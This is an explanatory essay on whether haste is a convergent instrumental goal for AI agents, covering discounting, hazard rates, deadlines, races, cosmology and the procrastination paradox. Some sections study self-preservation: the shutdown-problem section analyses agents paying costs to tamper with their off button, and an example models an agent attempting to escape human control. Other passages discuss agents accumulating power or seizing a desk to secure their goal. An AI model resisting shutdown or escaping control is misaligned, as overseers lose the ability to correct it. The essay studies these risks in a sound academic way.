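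Thorstad also questions whether what holds for most reward assignments holds for most agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have become one, because his upbringing made his actual values far more likely than the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't change that. Training might likewise make some rewards much more likely than their rearrangements.

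These objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts of what real systems will seek. They don't affect the mathematics or the narrower point about discounting. An agent has a reason to keep later options open if it cares about later steps and those options could serve its goal, but not if it looks only one step ahead. The objections also don't affect the growth model, because it starts from a known goal and doesn't count reward assignments. But that model applies only to agents whose goals require more resources, and training could produce agents with other goals.

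### Building agents that discount steeply

If patience gives agents a reason to accumulate power, designers could try to make agents impatient. An agent that hardly values what happens next month has little to gain from a plan that takes years. It would also have no reason to remove its own constant discount rate, because the benefits of becoming patient would come too late to matter much to it.

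How steep the discounting must be depends on the size of the prize and the time needed to win it. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, or a little over 2⁹². Suppose an agent can make a single one-gram paperclip now or turn the whole planet into paperclips later. If the value of a paperclip halves every hour, the agent will prefer the single paperclip when converting the planet takes 93 hours or more. With a half-life of three years, it would choose to convert the planet even if the conversion took 270 years. A prize a thousand times larger would add only about ten half-lives to these limits, so the half-life matters far more than the size of the prize.

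Moderate discounting could still help if the agent's goal were very cheap to satisfy. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* is an online discussion of this idea, and *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* includes the example of an agent that cares only about how long a tungsten cube stays on a certain desk. Its utility is

∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) × C(t) dt

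where t is in years and C(t) is 1 when the cube is on the desk and 0 when it isn't. The rate of 0.231 takes off about 21% a year, which gives a half-life of three years. Half of the possible utility therefore comes from the first three years, the period in which the developers expect to use the system, and half from the rest of history.

Because this agent discounts the future, the developers can offer it nearly everything it wants while giving up very little. If it expects them to leave the cube in place for 30 years, it already expects 99.9% of the possible utility, and seizing control of the desk could add at most 0.1%. If a failed attempt would lead the developers to remove the cube, the agent would try now only if it was at least 99.9% sure of success. An agent that valued every year of the next million equally would get only 0.003% of its possible utility from the same 30 years, so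 the offer would give it little reason to behave.

The arrangement works only while the agent expects it to continue. If the agent learned that it was about to lose the cube, it would lose little more by breaking the arrangement. It might also try to guard the desk. Bostrom argues that an agent that cares only about one small region could still use resources from far outside it to build defences. Discounting gives the cube agent little reason to build slow defences, since any that took 30 years to build could protect only the last 0.1% of the utility. Quick defences could still be worth building.

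The cube was meant as an alternative to making the agent want short-term reward. With a cube, developers needn't worry about how satisfying the agent's desire affects training and use, and it is clearer what counts as satisfying it. But the commenter guesses that a disadvantage outweighs these advantages. AI systems will probably crave reward anyway, and strengthening that craving is likely to be easier than making them care about a cube. The comment includes no experiment to test this.

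### Problems with impatient agents

Steep discounting also makes an agent much less useful. With a half-life of one hour, a result that takes ten hours is worth about a thousandth of the same result now, so the agent would have almost no reason to work on a long research project. Its designers could reward it for each small step instead, but somebody else would have to plan the project and judge whether each step helped.

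Impatience does not reliably prevent the agent from accumulating power either. In the growth model, an agent keeps investing whenever its resources double in less time than its half-life. A half-life of one day would discourage it from building factories, but not from copying itself across computers if the number of copies doubled every hour. The model also assumes that growth and production compete for the same resources. If making paperclips gives the agent more machines as a by-product, its power grows even if it values only the next few minutes. And discounting would not deter the agent from pursuing a small chance of an enormous reward that would arrive almost at once.

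A hasty agent may also act before it is ready. Suppose an agent could try to escape human control now with a 10% chance of success, or wait a year and have a 90% chance. With a half-life of three months, success a year from now is worth a sixteenth as much as success today. Waiting is therefore worth 5.6% of immediate success, while trying now is worth 10%, so the agent tries now. Developers might prefer this to a patient agent that hides its plans until it can win, since a failed attempt would warn them. But the attempt could do serious damage, and the agent would give little weight to damage that its developers discovered and punished a year later.

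Impatient agents might also lose influence to patient ones. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, earn 5% a year, and each year spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate. This is the best policy when each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. If one agent's discount rate is 1%, its wealth grows by 4% a year. If the other's is 10%, its wealth shrinks by 5% a year. The patient agent is about 90 times richer after 50 years and about 8,000 times richer after 100.

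This calculation assumes that both agents have secure property and the same chances to invest. If agents can seize resources by arriving first, the impatient one may take them while the other is still building. Taxes, theft or a limit on ownership could also prevent one agent from ending up with nearly everything. But under stable property rules, patience alone is enough to concentrate wealth. A developer who made only impatient agents would not make the future safe, because patient agents built by others could come to own most of the wealth. Steep discounting therefore seems better suited to testing an early system than to protecting a world in which many developers build agents.

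### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, links an agent's patience to the difficulty of turning it off. He considers agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button only by spending time or resources. He argues that this won't always deter them, because any agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

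His proof compares sequences of utilities, one number for each step. Suppose an agent would rather get 5 now and 5 at the next step than get 5 now and then be shut down. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer 4 now and 7 next to 5 now and 5 next. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer 4 now and 7 next to 5 now followed by shutdown. It will give up 1 unit of utility now to keep running and get 7 at the next step.

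If the agent instead prefers being shut down to continuing, the same kind of argument shows that it will sometimes accept a loss to get the button pressed. If it is indifferent between the two, both results follow. Thornley adds that more patient agents will accept greater losses. For an agent that discounts, a simple case makes the size of the effect clear. Let the agent earn 5 at every step for as long as it runs, and nothing after shutdown. If somebody is about to press the button, the most it would give up now to keep running forever is 5γ/(1 − γ):

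| Discount factor | Most the agent would give up now |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 495 |

Steep discounting greatly reduces this sacrifice, but eliminates it only at γ = 0. Thornley assumes very little patience. In at least one case, the agent must give up some utility at an earlier step for more at a later one, and in at least one case it must refuse more utility now because it would lose too much later. Even an agent with γ = 0.01 meets this condition, since it would give up 1 unit of utility now for 101 at the next step. He thinks an agent without this much patience would be of little use, because it would consider only the moment before its next action and would seem to flail wildly.

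The theorem also assumes that the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive, and that it can rank any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. Finally, it assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and about when the button is pressed. All of these assumptions hold for an agent that just maximizes a discounted sum of utilities. The last assumption excludes an agent that dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake. Designers could try to train such a dislike, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident it was strong and general enough.

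Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that some trades of this kind exist. In the example, the agent gains 2 at the next step as well as avoiding shutdown, and such a trade may not be available. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of AI shutdown, notes that Thornley leaves open whether manipulating the button would in practice always require a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. A well-protected button might stop an agent with γ = 0.5 but not one with γ = 0.99. If tampering requires almost no sacrifice, both agents would tamper.

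The agent's preference about shutdown might also change when people ask it to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that such a request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would take this into account. He is responding to a different theorem of Thornley's, but the argument applies here too. A patient agent that came to expect harm from continuing would accept a loss in order to be shut down. This is reassuring only if the agent cares about the harm people are worried about.

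Thornley's own research is on agents that can't rank some pairs of prospects. Such an agent could prefer finding five facts to finding four in the same amount of time, yet have no preference between a short run and a long one. It could be patient within a run of any length without wanting to make the run longer. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each game length and chose almost at random between lengths.

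That neutrality has a drawback too, because it can lead an agent to pass up large rewards. In an example from Thorstad, a game with two coins ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more steps. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and would do so even if the extra steps gave access to a thousand coins.

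## Reasons to hurry that do not depend on discounting

Built-in discounting affects only the agents that have it, so if speed is a convergent instrumental value, something else has to explain it. The reasons can differ from goal to goal, as long as agents with most goals, in most situations, have at least one reason to hurry and no stronger reason to wait.

### Early resources and early improvements

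Omohundro left speed off his first list of drives but later gave several arguments for haste. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that agents will want to acquire resources quickly because they can then use them for longer, and because the first to arrive can keep others out. He also argues that an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement only once but benefits from it for the rest of its life, so it gains more by improving sooner.

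Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible by day 1,000, when its project ends. A machine that makes 100 a day will produce 90,000 if the agent acquires it on day 100, and 80,000 if it acquires it on day 200. Each day of delay means 100 fewer paperclips, even though the agent doesn't care when they are made. Now suppose a better design would add 10 paperclips a day but use up wire that could have made 2,000. Installing it on day 100 gains 7,000 paperclips, installing it on day 700 gains 1,000, and after day 800 it isn't worth installing.

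This reason to hurry depends mostly on the fixed end date. If the machine wears out after 900 days of use, and the agent can run it whenever it likes, it makes 90,000 paperclips whether it starts on day 100 or day 200. If the project never ends and the agent maximizes average reward, a hundred idle days at the start don't affect the long-run average. Extra use of the machine must also serve the agent's goal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips needs the machine for only about eight hours, which can be any eight hours before the end.

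Both arguments concern the means to a goal, so they don't show that the agent will reach the goal early. An agent can rush to claim a mine and then leave the ore in the ground for a century. The patient investor in the growth model would behave similarly, since it does best by collecting resources as early as possible and converting them as late as possible.

### Risk that works like a discount rate

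Danger gives a more general reason to hurry. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per period that something destroys or stops the project. The project survives n periods with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so a prize V that the agent would collect after n periods is worth

(1 − h)ⁿ × V

A constant hazard rate h has the same effect as discounting with γ = 1 − h. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, an agent completes a ten-year project 60% of the time, a twenty-year project 36% of the time and a fifty-year project 8% of the time. It would give up as much as 5% of its chance of success to finish a year sooner, as would an agent that faces no hazard but discounts with γ = 0.95. If an agent facing the hazard also discounts, its overall factor is γ × (1 − h).

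The risk that a project will fail before it is finished is the best argument that speed is convergent, because almost any project faces it. The argument applies even if the agent doesn't want to survive for its own sake or want large amounts of anything. But the goal must be one that stays achieved. If an agent wants a statue to be standing in a hundred years, and the finished statue would face the same yearly danger as the workshop, finishing early doesn't make the statue safer.

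The danger must also come from the passing of time. If a rocket has a 5% chance of exploding at each launch and is safe in its hangar, the agent loses nothing by leaving it there for a year.

Even when the argument applies, it may give the agent only a very weak reason to hurry. A hazard rate of 5% a year is about six in a million per hour, so an agent with a short task would give up at most 0.0006% of its chance of success to finish an hour sooner. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 per minute would give up 45% to save the same hour. A breakdown risk of 5% a year therefore can't explain why a system cuts corners to save a few minutes.

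The match with a constant discount factor also requires the hazard rate to be constant and known. Suppose an agent thinks the danger is equally likely to be 10% a year or zero. Viewed from today, delaying from now to next year reduces its chance of success by 5%, but delaying from year 20 to year 21 reduces it by only about 1%, because a project that survives 20 years probably faced no danger. The agent therefore minds a distant delay less than a near one, as a hyperbolic discounter does, but it will not regret its plans later, because they already allow for what it would learn by surviving.

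### Protection and successors

An agent can often reduce the danger it faces next year, but it can't change how much it discounts next year. If the agent with the ten-year project and the 5% hazard rate could first spend a year on protection that would cut the rate to 1%, its chance of success would rise from 60% to 86% (0.95 × 0.99¹⁰), so it should accept the delay. A discounter with γ = 0.95 in a safe world would refuse, because the extra year would only lower the value of its project from 0.60 to 0.57.

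The same danger can also make an agent slower, because protecting itself takes time. Omohundro expects agents to strengthen their hardware and keep spare copies of their data in different places. If these precautions work well, the agent has less reason to hurry afterwards, so self-preservation and speed are partly substitutes.

An agent's reason to hurry also depends on the hazard rate of its project, which can be much lower than its own. Omohundro notes that agents can protect their goals by making copies of themselves or creating other agents to carry on the work. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of destruction each year, but nine times out of ten a successor takes over without losing any time. The project then fails at a rate of 0.5% a year, and a ten-year project succeeds 95% of the time. The agent would give up 0.5% of its chance of success to save a year, a tenth of what it would give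 up without successors.

Successors help only if the agent doesn't care who finishes the task. An agent that wants a bridge to exist can let another agent build it, but one that wants to receive rewards itself has to survive to collect them. Omohundro adds that an agent with copies will usually still want to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. Copies also protect less against a danger that threatens them all, such as a decision by the authorities to shut down every copy.

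### Tyler's test for derived discounting

In the forum debate that included the argument about chess programs, Tyler proposed a test for whether an agent's discounting is derived or built in. If its apparent discount rate changes with the risk it faces, the discounting is derived. If the agent remains just as impatient after moving to a safer life, the discounting is probably part of what it ultimately wants.

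The other commenter objected that any rational agent becomes more patient when danger falls, even one that also has built-in discounting. A change therefore shows that the agent takes account of risk, but not that risk explains all of its impatience. Tyler's fuller version of the test deals with this. An observer works out how much discounting the risks alone would justify and treats any difference as built in. Here is the largest share of its chance of success that each of three agents would give up to finish a year sooner:

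| Hazard rate per year | No built-in discounting | Built-in γ = 0.99 | Built-in γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

All three become more patient as the danger falls, and the bottom row shows how much of their impatience is built in. An agent that would give up 6% might be a mild discounter in a dangerous place or a steep discounter in a fairly safe one.

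The test works only if the agent believes the danger has changed and its other reasons for haste stay the same. An agent that doesn't discount might still be impatient in perfect safety if it has a deadline or other jobs to do.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) in effect runs this test on a mathematical model. Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people alive today count. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

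In Bostrom's model, if safety research lowers the risk over time, people should sometimes wait, but usually for less than ten years, because they keep dying in the meantime. This result does not require discounting. The best pause becomes longer if ordinary mortality falls sharply before launch and shorter if mortality doubles, so the haste in the model is derived at least partly from the death rate.

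With a built-in discount rate of 3% a year, the fall in mortality lengthens the pause only modestly. Bostrom says this is because most of the safety gains come early and the discount rate is by then much larger than the death rate. With a rate of 1.5%, the pauses are longer.

Built-in discounting doesn't always add to the haste. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, a higher discount rate makes people wait longer, because the launch could kill them now, while most of what they stand to gain is centuries away and heavily discounted. If life would also be much better, a higher rate makes them launch sooner, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement. The exact delays depend on assumed rates of safety progress that nobody has measured, but the model does show that the same discount rate can cause haste or delay.

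Bostrom also mentions a simpler model by Binder (2021). The model's rule applies to any agent preparing for a risky attempt: keep preparing until the proportional improvement in the chance of success falls to the hazard rate. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year. If another year of preparation would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, the agent should wait. If it would raise the chance only from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5%, the agent should act.

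### The go player and the next game

An agent in no danger may still want to finish a job quickly so it can start the next one. The commenter who argued with Tyler gave the example of someone who plays the board game go in a coffee shop, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each defeat. The player wins 70% of slow games, which take an hour, and 60% of fast games, which take 20 minutes. A new game begins as soon as the last one ends.

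A slow game takes an hour and earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. A fast game earns only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points but takes 20 minutes, so fast play earns 0.6 points an hour. A player who expects to go on playing should therefore play fast. Slow play gains an extra 0.2 points in the current game, but the player could have used the extra 40 minutes to earn 0.4 points from two more fast games. Economists call those forgone points an opportunity cost.

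If there is only one game to play, the player should play it slowly, since a slow game earns 0.4 points and a fast game 0.2. The same is true with ten opponents who will each play once, if there is time for ten slow games, because slow play then earns 4 points in total and fast play earns 2. The player has reason to hurry only when there isn't enough time to play every available opponent slowly. In an eight-hour day with unlimited opponents, fast play earns 4.8 points and slow play 3.2.

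Opportunity cost can explain strong haste over short periods, as when the go player gives up a seventh of its chance of winning to save 40 minutes. A small yearly hazard rate can't explain this. But opportunity cost doesn't apply to an agent that has a one-off goal and nothing else worth doing with its time.

It also requires jobs to compete for the same time. If the player could make a copy of itself for each of the ten opponents, all ten copies could play slowly at once. An agent that can easily copy itself therefore has less reason to rush each job, unless computing power is scarce and the copies must compete for it.

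### Deadlines

A deadline gives an agent a reason to finish by a certain time, but no reason to finish any sooner. In the earlier choice between a 10-step plan that succeeds 80% of the time and a 40-step plan that succeeds 95% of the time, an agent with γ = 1 prefers the slow plan. It should switch to the fast plan if the deadline is step 39, but keep the slow one if the deadline is step 40.

When an agent doesn't know how long a job will take, it may need to start early. Suppose a job will take somewhere between 5 and 15 days, with every length equally likely, and is due in 12. Starting now gives a 70% chance of finishing on time, and each day's delay lowers that by 10 percentage points. If the job is due in 30 days, the agent can wait 15 days without losing anything. An uncertain deadline has a similar effect. If a deadline that hasn't yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in any period,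 it has a constant hazard rate.

Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), gives several examples of how the value of speed can jump at a threshold. An earthquake warning system in Japan stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which is possible only if detection, transmission and reaction are fast enough in total. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether to fire. Electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and engineers have since used faster processors mostly to make the decision more sophisticated. Similarly, a car navigation program was good enough once it could plan a route in under a minute, and further speed was only a convenience.

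Sandberg also points out that people and organizations have limited time, such as a human lifetime or the period until the next budget. An AI agent with a fixed allowance of computing time would too. Deadlines can therefore be a reason to hurry for agents with almost any kind of goal, but only when the agent has little slack and can't move the date. An agent that has a year for a task it could finish in a day should spend more time getting the result right.

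### Rivals and the first-mover advantage

Omohundro's point about keeping others out is a reason to arrive before a rival. Suppose a mineral deposit is worth 100 to whoever claims it first, and a rival will arrive on day 50. An agent that would otherwise arrive on day 60 should be willing to spend up to 100 to arrive on day 49, but nothing extra to arrive on day 10. If the agent doesn't know when the rival will arrive, and each of the next hundred days is equally likely, each day of delay lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point.

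The benefit depends only on relative speed. If both agents took twice as long, the same one would win. Both could therefore gain by agreeing to slow down, if each could trust the other to do so. Without an agreement, each may keep using more resources to get ahead, until together they have used more than the deposit is worth.

Sandberg argues that when the fastest competitor takes most of the gains, it can be rational to go faster than would otherwise be efficient, at least until slower competitors leave the market. He cites an estimate that a one-millisecond advantage in stock trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Traders in such markets have no time to check the information they react to. In 2013, for example, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War.

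In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to neglect safety, and public information about one another's progress increases the danger. Rivalry can therefore lead an agent to accept a large loss of reliability, whatever its discount factor.

Competition for resources can give agents with many different final goals a reason to hurry, because they may want the same land, energy or computers. This reason applies only when a rival could get the resource first and whoever gets it can keep it. An agent can take its time if it has no rivals, is far ahead of them, or has a goal that someone else is happy to achieve for it.

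### What faster computation buys and what it costs

Many agents would want faster computing, but it brings a goal closer only if computing was the bottleneck. Suppose a building project takes 100 days, and the agent spends 40 of them calculating and 60 waiting for concrete to set. Doubling the agent's computing speed saves 20 days, and even an infinitely fast computer would save only 40. Sandberg expects this problem to become common. Machines and materials respond slowly, and signals already travel close to the speed of light, so a faster processor often just sits idle for longer.

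For research, Sandberg uses Bostrom's idea that if somebody else would eventually have made a discovery, making it early is worth only the benefit of having it in the meantime. A cure that saves 1,000 lives a year, found three years early, saves 3,000 people who would otherwise have died, however many it saves in later centuries. This gives an agent a reason to hurry if it wants to save as many people as possible, but not if it only wants the cure to exist at some point.

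Wanting an early result can also be a reason to start late. Sandberg cites work by Gottbrath and colleagues (1999) on large calculations at a time when computers are getting faster. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and a calculation would take ten years on today's machine. If the agent waits t years to buy a machine, it finishes after

t + 10 × 2^(−t/2)

years. This is smallest when t is about 3.6, and the agent then finishes after 6.5 years instead of 10. For a calculation of less than about 2.9 years, it should start at once. The rule assumes that the agent can't move a half-finished calculation to a better machine.

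Haste can cause problems beyond errors in a single job. Sandberg notes that a decision can't sensibly come before the information it depends on, so once computing is fast, an agent can decide sooner only by accepting more uncertainty. If the action is irreversible, such as publishing a secret, the agent also loses the chance to choose better later. A fast process can also move too quickly for whoever is supposed to control it. Markets have automatic circuit breakers for this reason, but these stop only the kinds of trouble their designers described in advance.

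According to Sandberg, a system that changes too much in a given period loses its identity, though the same changes may do no harm if made gradually. If so, speed would conflict with goal-content integrity, one of the values on Bostrom's list, for an agent that modifies itself.

The hazard argument for speed covers only state risks. Sandberg takes the term from Bostrom, who distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as a situation does, from a transition risk, which comes from leaving it. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and a radical disarmament deal would carry a transition risk. Moving faster reduces state risks, while taking more time to prepare reduces transition risks. Sandberg adds that fast change usually makes the future more uncertain and so leads to steeper discounting. If he is right, agents that hurry may give one another more reason to hurry.

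### Galaxies and starlight lost to delay

The largest losses from delay come from the expansion of the universe. This expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and calls the region inside it the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies now observable. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach.

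An agent that wants to use as many galaxies as possible therefore has a reason to set out soon, even if it doesn't discount. But taking one light year off the radius removes only about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume, so the agent would accept a delay of roughly 50 million years to raise its chance of success by one percent of its current value.

The argument also depends on cosmology. According to *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), a limit of this kind exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that his figures may not hold if the standard model of cosmology is wrong. The limit does not affect a goal that needs only our own group of 55 or so galaxies, because gravity holds the group together.

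Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers a different loss, the fuel that stars burn before an advanced civilization can use it to support worthwhile lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, to contain 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Delaying its settlement by a century would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

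Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. On his estimate, reducing the risk of permanent failure by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who accepts this estimate would give up at most about a billionth of their chance of success to save a year. The loss per second is enormous only because the future at stake is so valuable, and a more valuable future would raise the value of safety by the same factor.

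This reasoning assumes that the goal is to create as much value as possible, and that value keeps adding up as the number of lives grows. Bostrom concludes that people who care mainly about those already alive should put more emphasis on speed, because they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this second view. He explains in the preface to an online version that he had planned to analyse the first view as well but left it out for length, so the paper doesn't withdraw his earlier conclusion. The reason to hurry in this model is the human death rate, which is about one person in 40 each year. That share is more than a hundred million times larger than the share of reachable galaxies lost in a year.

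## Goals for which waiting is as good or better

An agent that doesn't discount the future has no reason to hurry if it faces no danger, deadlines, rivals or other jobs. The argument that speed is not a convergent instrumental value starts from this point. Many ordinary goals, such as proving a theorem or building a bridge, only have to be achieved once, with no set date. For some other goals, the agent does better the longer it waits.

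### Indifference to dates

Suppose an agent's only goal is to publish a correct proof of a certain theorem. It can publish only once, and a correct proof is worth 1 while an incorrect one is worth 0. Its current draft has a 99% chance of being correct. If nothing can go wrong in the meantime, publishing the draft has an expected value of 0.99 whether the agent does it today or in a thousand years, so the agent loses nothing by waiting.

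An agent that is indifferent to when it publishes may well publish today, perhaps because its program considers that option first. But any advantage, however small, breaks the tie. The agent will spend a million years checking a proof if that would raise the chance of a correct proof from 99% to 99.1%. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per year would not wait even six weeks for the same gain.

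People who ask for a proof usually want it in their own lifetimes. If the designers leave that wish out of the agent's goal, the agent has no reason of its own to act on it.

Checking can also go on forever. Suppose each check halves the remaining chance of a mistake. The proof is then 99.5% certain after one check, 99.75% after two and about 99.999% after ten. Another check always helps a little, so an agent that publishes only when it can no longer improve the proof never publishes.

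### When the next date is always better

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed a puzzle about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Hutter's agent, which can cash in once for a reward of (k − 1)/k at step k, has the same problem, although its reward never reaches 1.

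No policy is best for Hutter's agent. Cashing in at step k + 1 earns k/(k + 1), which is 1/(k(k + 1)) more than cashing in at step k, so any policy that cashes in can be improved by waiting one more step. The only other policy, never cashing in, earns nothing, which is less than the 1/2 earned at step 2.

The agent doesn't have to wait forever. It could commit to step 1,000 and collect 0.999, which is within 0.001 of any reward it could get. It ends up with nothing only if it decides again at each step and always prefers the slightly larger reward. Hutter sums up the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy". A designer can prevent it by making the agent accept any reward close enough to the limit, but the goal doesn't determine how close that must be.

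A known last step restores a best policy but produces no haste, since the agent then acts at the last possible moment.

Discounting gives an earlier date. At step k, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if

γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k

which simplifies to k < 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the agent waits until step 10, and at γ = 0.9999 until step 100. (In both cases the following step would be exactly as good.) As γ approaches 1, the best step moves away without limit. Hutter points out that the designer therefore has to fix a γ below 1 in advance, and that it is unclear how to choose it.

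He is more favorable to an agent whose weight on step k falls roughly like 1/k². Its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, and it never changes its mind about its plans. In his example, this agent would take its reward at step 2. But this discount is too weak for some other rewards. If the reward at step k were k² and the weight were 1/(k(k + 1)), the weighted value would be k/(k + 1), which keeps rising, so the agent would again wait forever.

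Discounting restores a best time to collect the reward only if the discount rate eventually exceeds the reward's growth rate. If the wine's value starts at zero and rises by the same amount each year, an owner with a discount rate of 1% a year should drink it after 100 years. If its value grows by 5% a year, the same owner never drinks it, for the same reason that the patient investor in the growth model never stops investing.

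The commenter who invented the go player also described how it could forever postpone playing. For a week of lessons from a local professional, the player gives up 50 points and a week at the coffee shop, and the lessons turn 1% of its losses into wins. Suppose the player spends 40 hours a week on fast games. It plays 120, wins 72 and loses 48, which earns it 24 points, so it gives up 74 points in total for a week of lessons. Afterwards it loses about half a game less each week, which is worth 0.96 points. It recovers the 74 points after about 77 weeks of play, so it should take the lessons if it will play forever.

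The same reasoning applies to a second week of lessons, which takes about 79 weeks to break even. After 300 weeks of lessons, the next one takes about 3,500 weeks to break even, but an immortal player still gains by taking it. If the player follows this reasoning every week, it never plays another game and loses 50 points a week forever. Although it is busy the whole time, it does worse than Hutter's agent, which gets nothing.

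A player who knows that the coffee shop will close in a year should take no lessons. A player who discounts the future by a factor of 0.999 per week, or about 5% a year, should take lessons for 182 weeks and play from then on. This player starts sooner than it would without discounting, but still prepares for three and a half years.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put off a task forever when waiting gains it nothing. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants somebody to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step, with the same program. The agent reasons as follows:

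1. Suppose it doesn't press the button now.
2. At the next step it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will be pressed later anyway.
3. In both cases, somebody eventually presses the button.
4. It is therefore fine not to press the button now.

The same argument is available at every step, so nobody ever presses the button.

The EverBetter Wine owner and Hutter's agent have no best policy. The button agent has many, since pressing at any step fully achieves its goal. Its mistake is to believe falsely that it will press later. Its only reason for waiting at each step is that it expects to press at a later one, and the steps never end. If there were a known last step, an agent that reached it without having pressed would have to press then.

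Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could safely approve changes to its own program. Their agent departs from a default action only if it finds a mathematical proof that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor that works in the same way, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this impossible if both use the same logical theory. According to the theorem, a theory that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement itself. A theory that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove everything, including that any action is safe.

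An agent that doesn't trust its own theory in this way has the opposite problem, the Löbian obstacle. It can't approve even an obviously harmless change to itself if the changed version would still rely on the same kind of proof. This is an advantage in the button case, because the agent can't prove that waiting is safe and so takes its default action, which is to press. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The warning also applies to the two logics presented in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which avoid the obstacle.

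Using a different theory for each successor doesn't automatically help. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories that all include ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, all of them have only "nonstandard" models. Roughly, they can be true only of number systems with extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. An agent might then conclude that the button will be pressed at step n, where n is one of these extra numbers and so is never reached. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves without reason are usually consistent but unsound, and are likely to put tasks off forever.

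Fallenstein and Soares offer two partial solutions. In the first, each successor uses a weaker theory than the agent before it. An agent that starts at level seven can justify seven handovers, so it could put off pressing the button seven times and would then have to press it. The second allows an endless series of sound theories, but each agent can trust the next only about certain claims, such as "up to step n, the system has not destroyed the world" for every n. A computer can check each instance of such a claim. The claim that somebody will eventually press the button can't be checked this way, because no finite period without a press disproves it.

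The second solution replaces the agent's single utility with a discounted sum over time. Events after a late enough step then have almost no effect on the total, so the agent can compare two plans by looking at finite stretches of them. The discounting is there to make the agent's reasoning work, not because success is worth less when it comes later. It may still make the agent hurry, because the agent loses something by waiting if every step after the button is pressed adds to the sum.

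Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same paradox. But their example depends on an agent that doesn't care at all when it finishes, so it is a weak guide to agents with even a slight reason to finish early.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The largest proposed gain from waiting comes from physics. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources and then stay dormant until the universe is much colder. They call this aestivation, meaning sleep through a hot season, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens. They assume that nearly all goals benefit from more computation, so the argument would apply to agents with many final goals.

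The argument depends on Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid erasing anything in much of its work by making each operation reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to prepare new memory. The cheapest place to get rid of the resulting heat is the coldest one available, which in the long run is the background radiation that fills space.

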